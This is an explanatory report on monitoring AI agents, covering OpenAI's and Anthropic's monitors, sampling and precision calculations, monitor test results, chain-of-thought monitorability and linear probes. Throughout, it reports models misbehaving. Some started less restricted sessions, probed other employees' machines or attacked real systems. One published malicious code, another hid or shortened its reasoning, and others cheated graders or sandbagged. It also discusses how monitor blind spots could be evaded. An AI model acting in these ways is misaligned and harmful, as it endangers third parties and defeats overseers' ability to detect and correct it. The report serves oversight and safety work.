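To test the new safeguards, OpenAI went back to a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran it there again. The model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because its choices vary and partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment exactly. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and that it judged all the misses to be of low severity. It describes three of them:

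- The model started a second agent session with a less restrictive setting that it didn't need.
- After noticing that a resource had disappeared, it explored other running machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.
- When its commands stopped responding, it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out and never ran.

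"Low severity" fairly describes what happened, but it understates the seriousness of what the model attempted. The third action could have destroyed other work on the machine and did no damage only because the command failed.

The monitor's recall is also unknown. OpenAI doesn't report how many environments it used, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught, or how often they interrupted harmless work. It chose the environments because the model had already misbehaved in them, so the results are weak evidence of how well the safeguards handle new kinds of misbehaviour. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI was relying partly on the same monitor to detect it. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

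### Blocking, pausing or reviewing afterwards

OpenAI's monitor pauses a run and leaves the decision to the user. After its July incidents, Anthropic built a stricter classifier for its evaluations. When a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Blocking prevents the harm, but each false alarm interrupts someone's work. Suppose a blocking monitor examines all of the imagined fleet's 2 million daily calls and wrongly stops one harmless call in 1,000. It then stops 2,000 harmless calls a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that a 200-call run has at least one is

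1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If each block ends the task, the operator loses nearly a fifth of its runs. At an error rate of one in 100,000 calls, it loses about 0.2% of them. Blocking therefore suits narrow, easily recognised categories of behaviour, such as attempts to leave a sandbox.

A pause makes false alarms less disruptive because the work can resume, but someone has to decide whether it should. The user who started the run knows the task best but may also be the most eager to see it finished, so the decision on serious flags should go to someone with no stake in the result.

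Reviewing runs afterwards delays nobody, so the monitor can be slower and more thorough. This works well when the operator can undo the harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry but couldn't undo the harm, because other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was only an early disclosure of research, but the same delay with customer data would have been far worse.

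Anthropic relies mainly on later review for its internal agents, and part of its argument is that a model that attacks at all would probably attack more than once. If a model attacks independently with probability p on each of n opportunities, the probability of exactly one attack is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and for large n it is then about 37%. Anthropic concludes that a model is more likely than not either never to attack or to attack at least twice. The calculation is right but supports the argument less than it seems to, because "never" accounts for 37 of the remaining 63 percentage points. At that value of p, a model that attacks at all attacks exactly once about 58% of the time, and this share is higher if attacks are rarer. The argument is strong only for a model that would attack many times. If the average is five attacks, a model that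 attacks at all stops at one only about 3% of the time. Later review therefore protects much better against repeated attacks than against a single rare one.

If a developer uses a monitor during training and a flag lowers the model's reward, the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of learning to avoid the behaviour. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments and says it modified the design to avoid encouraging models to evade the classifier.

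### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic reports that two monitors review traffic from most of its employees after the fact. Both ran on its model Claude Opus 4.6 in April. One reads only what the agent's model writes, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which normally includes the earlier steps of the agent's run.

| Internal traffic | The monitor reads | Share examined |
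|---|---|---:|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Calls that take actions, from the most common agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| A further sample of all traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

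The fuller monitor also reads everything that the output-only monitor flags. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives the same rates but describes the 0.02% sampling as inconsistent. By then, the fuller monitor had moved to the newer Opus 4.8, and roughly half of the text from common agent software reached it at some point.

The effect of sampling depends on how many chances a run offers. Suppose five calls in a bad run would each reveal the problem to anyone who read them, and the monitor samples calls independently at rate q. The probability that it reads at least one is

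1 − (1 − q)⁵

| Share of calls sampled | Chance of reading at least one of five revealing calls | Revealing calls needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 76% | 11 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | About 15,000 |

A monitor that reviews 25% of runs has a good chance of detecting a problem that occurs repeatedly. If it reviews only 0.2%, it will almost certainly miss a problem that occurs in a single run, but the operator may still learn about behaviour that occurs in thousands of runs.

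These figures are somewhat pessimistic for a monitor that reads the prompt, because the prompt of a call sampled later in the run includes the earlier steps. If the revealing calls come halfway through a 200-call run, the monitor could also see them by sampling any of the 100 later calls. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the probability of sampling at least one of those 100 is about 18%. The monitor then has to spot the problem in a long transcript, and monitors do worst on long transcripts. The figures are too optimistic if the operator samples whole runs instead of calls, since a 25% sample of runs misses three bad runs in four, however many revealing calls they contain.

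An agent that knew which traffic the monitors skipped could also do much better than chance at avoiding review. Anthropic says its monitoring has coverage gaps that an agent could in principle predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it, but withholds the details. It thinks its model Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit these weaknesses, partly because the model didn't name them when asked to guess. Anthropic acknowledges that this protection relies significantly on secrecy, which would fail if the details reached a model's training data or a capable attacker.

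rud.is adds that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is doubtful. By rud.is's own account, the main incident took place in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts. Anthropic also said in April that this monitoring left out most evaluations.

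### How the monitors performed in tests

Anthropic tested the fuller monitor in two versions, an earlier one that answered immediately and its replacement, which reasons first:

| Test material | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medium-effort attack strategies from a METR researcher, number mostly stopped | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The same researcher's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
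| Attacks written by a model | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Attacks from an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts showing recklessness or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The monitor did best on attacks written by a model or generated by Anthropic for the test, and worst on those from a researcher who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. The current version did better than the earlier one against the researcher's attacks, perhaps partly because they were developed mostly against the earlier version. One of the researcher's strategies defeated both versions almost every time. These results support Anthropic's best guess that recall is high for most kinds of misbehaviour by a coding agent but could be very low if the agent knew certain strategies.

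The output-only monitor flagged 96% of the conversations that Anthropic had selected because the model pursued its hidden task stealthily. It flagged only 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning texts, partly because it sometimes missed cases in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. It also flagged 1.2% of ordinary traffic.

Monitoring real use can catch problems that tests before release miss. Anthropic trained a model to start inserting flaws into code only once it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's audit of the model's behaviour didn't find this, but its monitoring did.

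A monitor that flags 1% of ordinary traffic will probably flag well over 1% of harmless runs if it checks each run many times. With 25% sampling, it would check a 200-call run about 50 times. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 39% of harmless runs of that length would get at least one. The real share is presumably lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text.

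Anthropic therefore passes the flags through a second stage, which removes common false alarms and summarises the rest. This stage discards 95% of the fuller monitor's flags. Researchers then read around 50 runs a week from the two monitors together and escalate the worrying ones.

A second stage can also discard the runs that matter. Anthropic planted the five transcripts from its internal exercise in one day's traffic, and four of them made it through the second stage. This is the right kind of test, but five transcripts are far too few. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, while 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 71% to 87%. Anthropic ran no such test for the output-only monitor, and it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how the changes affect recall.

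Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs on two occasions, separate from the deletion by unmonitored sub-agents. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to prioritise the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's internal use, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

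*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring from what the companies have published. It notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which reveals little if employees notice only obvious cases. It also objects that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. The April update includes one such result, the four out of five, but the sample is too small to answer the objection. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor in each kind of deployment and the share of planted attacks that reach human review. Multiplying the two figures would give a rough estimate of how often a person sees a bad run.

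### Monitors that share a blind spot

One objection is that Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor Claude models. If the agent and the monitor learned from similar data, they may misjudge the same actions as acceptable. A monitor might even recognise another instance of its own model and hide its misconduct.

Anthropic set up scenarios in which a misaligned model acting as a monitor might deliberately overlook another instance's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. The tests were few and not very realistic, and another Claude model graded most of the results, so they do little to answer the objection. Researchers provided better evidence by spending tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores, and they found few important misses.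 But researchers can also miss subtle problems, and the internal monitoring covers different transcripts.

Using several monitors reduces the risk of missing a bad run, but how much depends on how different the monitors are. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad runs. If their errors are independent, both miss the same run 4% of the time. If they always miss the same runs, the second monitor adds nothing, and 20% of bad runs still go undetected. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot covering 10% of bad runs, and the rest are independent, both miss about 11%, nearly three times the rate for fully independent errors.

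An operator with two monitors also has to choose whether to act on a flag from either one or only when both agree. Suppose the monitors are independent and each has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Acting on either flag gives 96% recall and a false-positive rate of nearly 2%, which suits an early stage with another filter behind it. Requiring both to agree lowers recall to 64% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, which suits a system that ends tasks automatically.

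An operator can make its monitors differ by using a model from another developer, but it must then either let that developer process its transcripts or run an open model itself. It can also give the monitors different material. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* compares monitors that see only an agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both, and a two-step design that extracts suspicious evidence and then evaluates it. An agent's misleading explanation can't influence a monitor that never sees it, but that monitor also lacks the best evidence of intent. Rules about network traffic and probes that read a model's activations differ even more, because neither depends on a model's judgement of a transcript.

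The operator should plant the same bad runs for every monitor and count those that all of them miss, because separate scores don't show which misses the monitors share. Of two versions of Anthropic's monitor, one caught six of the seven real transcripts and the other caught five, but the published figures don't show whether any transcript got past both.

### Three incidents that nobody noticed

Anthropic monitored its cybersecurity evaluations much less closely than its internal coding agents, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the consequences. In each evaluation, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environments connected to the internet, contrary to the prompt.

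In one evaluation, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but that did not make it stop.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's own security systems removed it. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it then persuaded itself that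 it was in a simulation.

In the last incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

A monitor given the scope could have detected all three. The models wrote about real systems in their reasoning, and the outbound traffic alone contradicted the claim that the environment had no internet access. But Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, and it doesn't say how large the sample was. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

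Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. It found suspicious transcripts that same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, it had identified the three incidents. That speed suggests reading the transcripts had been practical all along. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected the activity.

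Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. That criticism seems fair, since Anthropic itself says real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The fourth incident, from January, went undetected even longer.

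### What rare incidents do to precision

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which gives a realistic idea of how rare the runs a monitor is meant to detect can be. An operator shouldn't treat this as the normal rate of serious misbehaviour, because the runs were hacking tests with reduced safeguards and the review missed at least one incident.

At that rate, the imagined fleet's 10,000 daily runs would contain 0.43 bad ones, or about three a week. Suppose the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate for whole runs, and a second stage keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones:

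| Daily average | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the first stage | 0.38 | 100 | 0.4% |
| After the second stage | 0.36 | 2 | 15% |

The first stage alone would give reviewers about 260 false alarms for each real case. After the second stage, they get about 17 flags a week, two or three of them real, which a small team could read carefully. The pipeline still catches about 86% of bad runs.

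The result depends on a very good second stage. If it kept 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, roughly in line with Anthropic's limited figures, precision would be about 6% and overall recall 72%. A second stage that runs the same model on the same text may do worse, because it is likely to repeat the first stage's errors. Giving it new information, such as network records or the agent's register entry, helps.

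Some settings have far more bad runs. According to rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times in late July with several models, allowing internet access and removing some safeguards. In ten runs (about 8%), a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. At that rate, 89% of the runs flagged by the same first-stage monitor would be bad. An operator should estimate rates separately for each kind of work and monitor every run of the kinds where bad runs are common, because a single sampling rate for all runs would spend most of the effort on the safest ones.

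### From a flag to a decision

The person who receives a flag usually decides first whether the run can safely continue during the investigation, and works out later why the agent acted as it did. The decision depends on whether the agent is still active, whether its next steps could do lasting damage, and whether it can affect other agents or outsiders.

Written rules help because responders often have to decide at night and with little information. An operator might start with these:

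| What the flag shows | Immediate action | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a forbidden outside system, or use of someone else's credential | Stop the run and cancel its token | On-call responder, paged at once |
| An unauthorised change to permissions, logging or a shared service | Stop every run that may have used the change | On-call responder and the service's owner, paged at once |
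| An unexpected action that the operator can reverse | Pause the run | The agent's owner, within the hour |
| A misleading report with no other effect | None | A reviewer, within the week |

The person on call needs the authority to stop a run without asking its owner. Stopping a harmless evaluation may waste some hours of computing, but leaving a harmful one running can do far more damage. A rule to stop any run that uses a shared service without authorisation would have required the on-call staff at OpenAI to stop the evaluation they let continue on 27 June.

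Time limits for responders, such as those OpenAI has since introduced, must account for how fast agents work. An agent that makes 200 calls in two hours will make 50 more between an alert and a 30-minute response deadline. If all 50 agents at one of the imagined sites have the same fault, they will make 2,500 calls in that time. At this rate, each agent would make about 550 calls during a delay of five and a half hours, like OpenAI's on 19 July.

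A deadline for human responders works best with an automatic pause. For the most serious kinds of flag, the software can pause the run immediately and page a responder, so that a late answer delays the work rather than giving the agent more time to act. If nobody answers, the run should stay paused. This also makes slow responses on weekends much less risky.

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. A certificate agent that stops halfway may leave a website without a valid certificate, and a cooling controller has to hand over to the ordinary controller before it shuts down. The operator should decide in advance on a safe stopping state for each agent and record it in the register. The responder should copy the sandbox's memory and files before deleting it, because they may be the only record of a script that ran there. Searching for other runs with the same model and prompt version then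 shows whether the problem is wider.

Anthropic's process in April was less formal. Employees reported strange behaviour on internal Slack, and staff weighed several factors in deciding how much effort to spend on it. They were more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for major problems than for rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. That is a sensible use of time, but a rare failure may be the first sign of a major problem, as the first notes on OpenAI's package service were. Anthropic hasn't evaluated how well these investigations work, and it says they may not reliably catch subtle misbehaviour when the evidence is ambiguous.

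Dismissed flags need checking too. After reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags about training environments, Anthropic began tightening the criteria for dismissing one. An operator can require a written reason for every dismissal and have a second person reread a random tenth of them. With the two false flags a day in the example above, the second person would reread about six a month. The operator can also mix planted bad runs into the reviewers' queue to test whether the reviewers, as well as the monitor, recognise them.

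## Reading the model's written reasoning

A reviewer with a complete action log can see what an agent did but often not why. Suppose the certificate agent moves a server's old certificate to another folder. In one run, it writes in its chain of thought that it wants a spare copy in case the new certificate fails. In another, it writes that a final check fails whenever two certificates share a folder, and that moving one will make the check pass. The action logs are identical, and neither move does damage. But the agent's owner would want to know about the second run, because an agent that moves files to pass a check might do the same when the check matters.

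OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the model released on 3 September, describes a harder case, in which a model does badly on a safety test. Its actions seldom show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. A monitor can usually flag highly destructive actions without seeing the model's written reasoning, so the reasoning helps most when the misconduct is subtle.

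### Who can read it

Developers can read a model's raw reasoning, but most of their customers can't. OpenAI's monitors examine Astra's full chain of thought, while API users get summaries at best. The UK AI Security Institute planned to use those summaries to monitor its own hacking tests, but found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It couldn't see the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

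An operator that rents a model therefore depends largely on the developer to read the reasoning. OpenAI now monitors all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, and an operator should ask whether OpenAI will pass on what it finds. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines can keep and read the raw reasoning.

### Why the evidence is useful but fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard argument for reading this text. The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives two reasons to expect that a model's reasoning will reveal something about its plans.

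One reason a model's written reasoning can reveal its plans is that the model has to use the text as working memory for long ones. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which processes text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. As a simplified example, if each layer could do one step of a calculation, a model with 100 layers could do at most 100 steps that each depend on the one before, and then it would have to write something down.

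The other reason is habit. Models often write out their thinking even when they don't need to, and some have written that they intend to cheat or sabotage a task. Habit is the weaker protection, since training could remove it without making the model less capable.

Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will detect a harmful plan. A model might write down only the harmless part and work out the rest internally, or use words in ways people can't understand. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms require long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave open whether all do. An agent that already has an administrator's password may need very little reasoning to do great damage.

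Changes in how developers build models could weaken the evidence further. Training that rewards only correct answers puts little pressure on a model to keep its reasoning in readable English. New architectures could let models do more reasoning steps without writing them out. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

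### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests in December 2025 and released most of the data for them in April 2026. In each test, a model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. There are three kinds of question:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the model's answer.
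- **Process.** The task has few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as the theorems it applied.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

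A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing has a monitorability score of 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. The monitor from the first worked example would score 0.79, although more than nine in ten of its flags were false. A monitor with a high score can therefore still raise more false alarms than an operator can manage.

Intervention tests must account for the chance that a model would have given the same answer without the hint. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Suppose a model picks answer B in 6 of the 30 runs without a hint and 21 of the 30 runs with one. The hint raised the rate from 20% to 70%, so it accounts for about 15 of the 21 answers, and a monitor should not find its influence in the other six.

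If a hint has no real effect, chance will still make it look effective in nearly half of all problems. OpenAI's original method kept those problems, so monitorability seemed to fall late in one training run, in a test of deliberate underperformance. The model had actually mostly stopped underperforming, which left the monitor with nothing to find. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs on each side to decide whether an effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score.

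Their tests check whether a particular monitor can reach the right conclusion from the model's text, even if the text leaves out some of the model's thinking. For example, a model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but any competent monitor can fill in that step. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score and describes monitorability as a property of the model alone, but the score still depends on the monitor. Two models' scores are comparable only if the same monitor read both models' text.

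Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a simpler approach in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They ask a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly. The test is easy enough to repeat after every change in training, but it measures only a model's ordinary behaviour, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

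### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

The system card compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Most of the decline came from shorter texts, some of them empty, that left out or weakened the evidence. Monitors that read both also did worse at most lengths. Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra, though part of that gain came from Astra being clumsier than Sol at concealing a leak in one test.

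Length explains only part of the decline. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers, though, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol more plainly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI doesn't think this wording proves deliberate concealment. Either way, a monitor has to judge what the code does as well as how the model describes it.

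Other measurements suggest that both of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for optimism have weakened:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, OpenAI (texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability, UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, UK AI Security Institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

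The first two rows measure controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this for a user might also do it to mislead a monitor. But controllability is only a rough warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and test.

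The last row, which bears on necessity, shows that Astra can solve problems about nine times as long as Sol can when neither writes anything, so Astra can do more without leaving a trace in the text. The Institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. It also didn't test whether Astra evades monitors. OpenAI did, by telling Astra to underperform on a test and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

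OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text. It asked Astra to secretly solve hard maths problems while writing software. Each problem took Astra at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with access to everything caught it every time. However, the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, and an operator seldom knows what a hidden task would be about.

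OpenAI justified the release partly on the grounds that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. But a monitor also raises fewer flags when it misses more misbehaviour. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor's recall would have to be slightly less than half as high for Astra as for Sol, say 37% instead of 80%. Lower recall probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since many of the serious actions were visible without the reasoning, but it could well explain part of it.

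The cause of the decline is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent during training, and quite confident that the new architecture isn't responsible for the rise in controllability. Controllability rose alongside Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. In January, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended that developers treat monitorability as a key metric when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds other ways to check alignment.

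### What OpenAI found when it read the old runs

The agents in the July breach wrote much more openly. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs, including the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage. Cheating had increased during that training. In most cases the model had found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run, it obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a reward.

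The model had also probed its surroundings more and more, especially when a tool was missing or broken. Some of these attempts solved the task and earned a reward, which made similar attempts more likely. OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they kept trying to collaborate in runs where the tool was switched off.

In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. An operator that only counted incidents would have missed this rise. Monitors should therefore record how serious each case is, and the operator should track the serious ones separately.

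OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would put the page before 04:38 on 10 July, at least nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents.

A competent monitor reading all of the models' written reasoning would probably have found something to flag by that deadline. By then, agents had had unauthorised internet access for about two days, set up two message boards and got around OpenAI's network controls. OpenAI describes the models' reasoning about deceiving the automated graders as highly explicit. In preliminary experiments, a separate OpenAI system that reviews risky tool calls would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tried on.

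But OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, after it had studied the incident and improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. It hasn't published a replay that shows which run would have triggered the page, or how many harmless runs would have too. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 harmless runs and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the security team would have received 30 false pages along with the real one. A convincing test would run the monitor over all the traffic from those days, in order, and count every page.

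An alert also has to lead to action, and the one about the June port sweep didn't. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. With these rules in place, an alert on 9 July would probably have prevented the breach. The same monitor may work less well on Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning.

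### How rewards can teach a model to hide its reasons

It may seem natural to train a model not to write about cheating. The trouble is that the model can avoid the penalty by giving up either the cheating or the writing. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point, that honest work succeeds 30% of the time, that cheating always succeeds, and that a grader deducts half a point when the reasoning mentions cheating:

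| What the model does | Average task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the penalty on open cheating, open and silent cheating earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour silence. The penalty makes silent cheating the best strategy. A penalty above 0.7 would make honest work earn more than open cheating, but silent cheating would still earn the most. It is better for the developer to fix the task so that cheating no longer earns more than honest work.

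The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model often produce both its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. Even fixing tasks that a monitor has flagged creates some pressure over many training runs, because the cheating that survives is the kind the monitor missed. Korbak and colleagues don't want an absolute ban on training the reasoning, since some forms of it might make models safer. This is reasonable, but a developer should at least know when it is training the reasoning.

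OpenAI and Anthropic both found in 2026 that they had accidentally graded chains of thought during training. OpenAI's policy is not to do this, but a new automated check revealed that it had happened in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident raised. Some doubt is appropriate, because a model that had learned to hide its reasons well would also be hard to catch in the follow-up tests.

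Anthropic traced its own accidents to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training tasks. In April it froze changes to those tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system, adding safeguards against training on reasoning text. It does not report any measurement of whether the affected models became harder to monitor, which would teach other developers more than the repair does.

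### Sincere reasoning that is wrong

A model can accurately describe the reasoning behind its actions and still mislead the reader, because it may be wrong about its situation. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models mostly took their prompt to be true and treated the real systems they found as part of a simulation.

Before publishing its malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 gave reasons for believing that its environment was staged. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the certificates on its connections, though they were genuine, and it took the machines' 2026 date as proof of staging. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors. The belief was probably sincere, since the model kept interpreting new events the same way. A monitor that searched its reasoning only for malicious intent could have passed the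 run as an honest attempt at an exercise.

The monitor therefore has to check what the model writes about its environment against what the operator knows. A rule could flag any run in which the model describes the environment as simulated while the network log contains connections to public addresses. Anthropic now also advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

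An agent may write about its limits and still violate them. The UK AI Security Institute examined a subset of Astra's runs in simulated hacking challenges. Astra considered the scope of its task in every one of these runs, and often went on to violate it. Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons, but the Institute can't yet tell how much this affected Astra's behavior.

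It can also be hard to tell whether a model's written reasoning is sincere. In August, Anthropic gave motivated reasoning as a preliminary explanation for its incidents. The models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. Two of Claude Opus 4.7's four runs fit this explanation, because the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. The text alone can't show whether such a conclusion guided the model or merely excused what it was already doing. Anthropic is rerunning the models in altered environments to see whether their behaviour changes, and is inspecting their internal states.

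## Reading the model's internal states

A model's written reasoning comes from a much larger calculation, most of which never appears as text. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list at each layer before choosing the next token. These numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so it produces 80 lists of several thousand numbers for every token.

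A model's activations may contain evidence that is missing from its chain of thought, because they exist whether or not the model writes anything about its purpose. This matters more as models such as Astra write down less. A single activation seldom has a meaning that a person could name, because the information usually lies in patterns across many activations. An operator can train a probe to detect a pattern chosen in advance, and running the probe on every call takes very little compute. Investigators with a few suspicious runs can use slower tools to look for patterns that nobody specified in advance.

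### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Write h for the list of activations at one layer (the activation vector), w for the list of weights, and b for a fixed number that shifts the total:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −1, then w·h = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding b gives 0.5, and applying the logistic function σ gives a score of 0.62.

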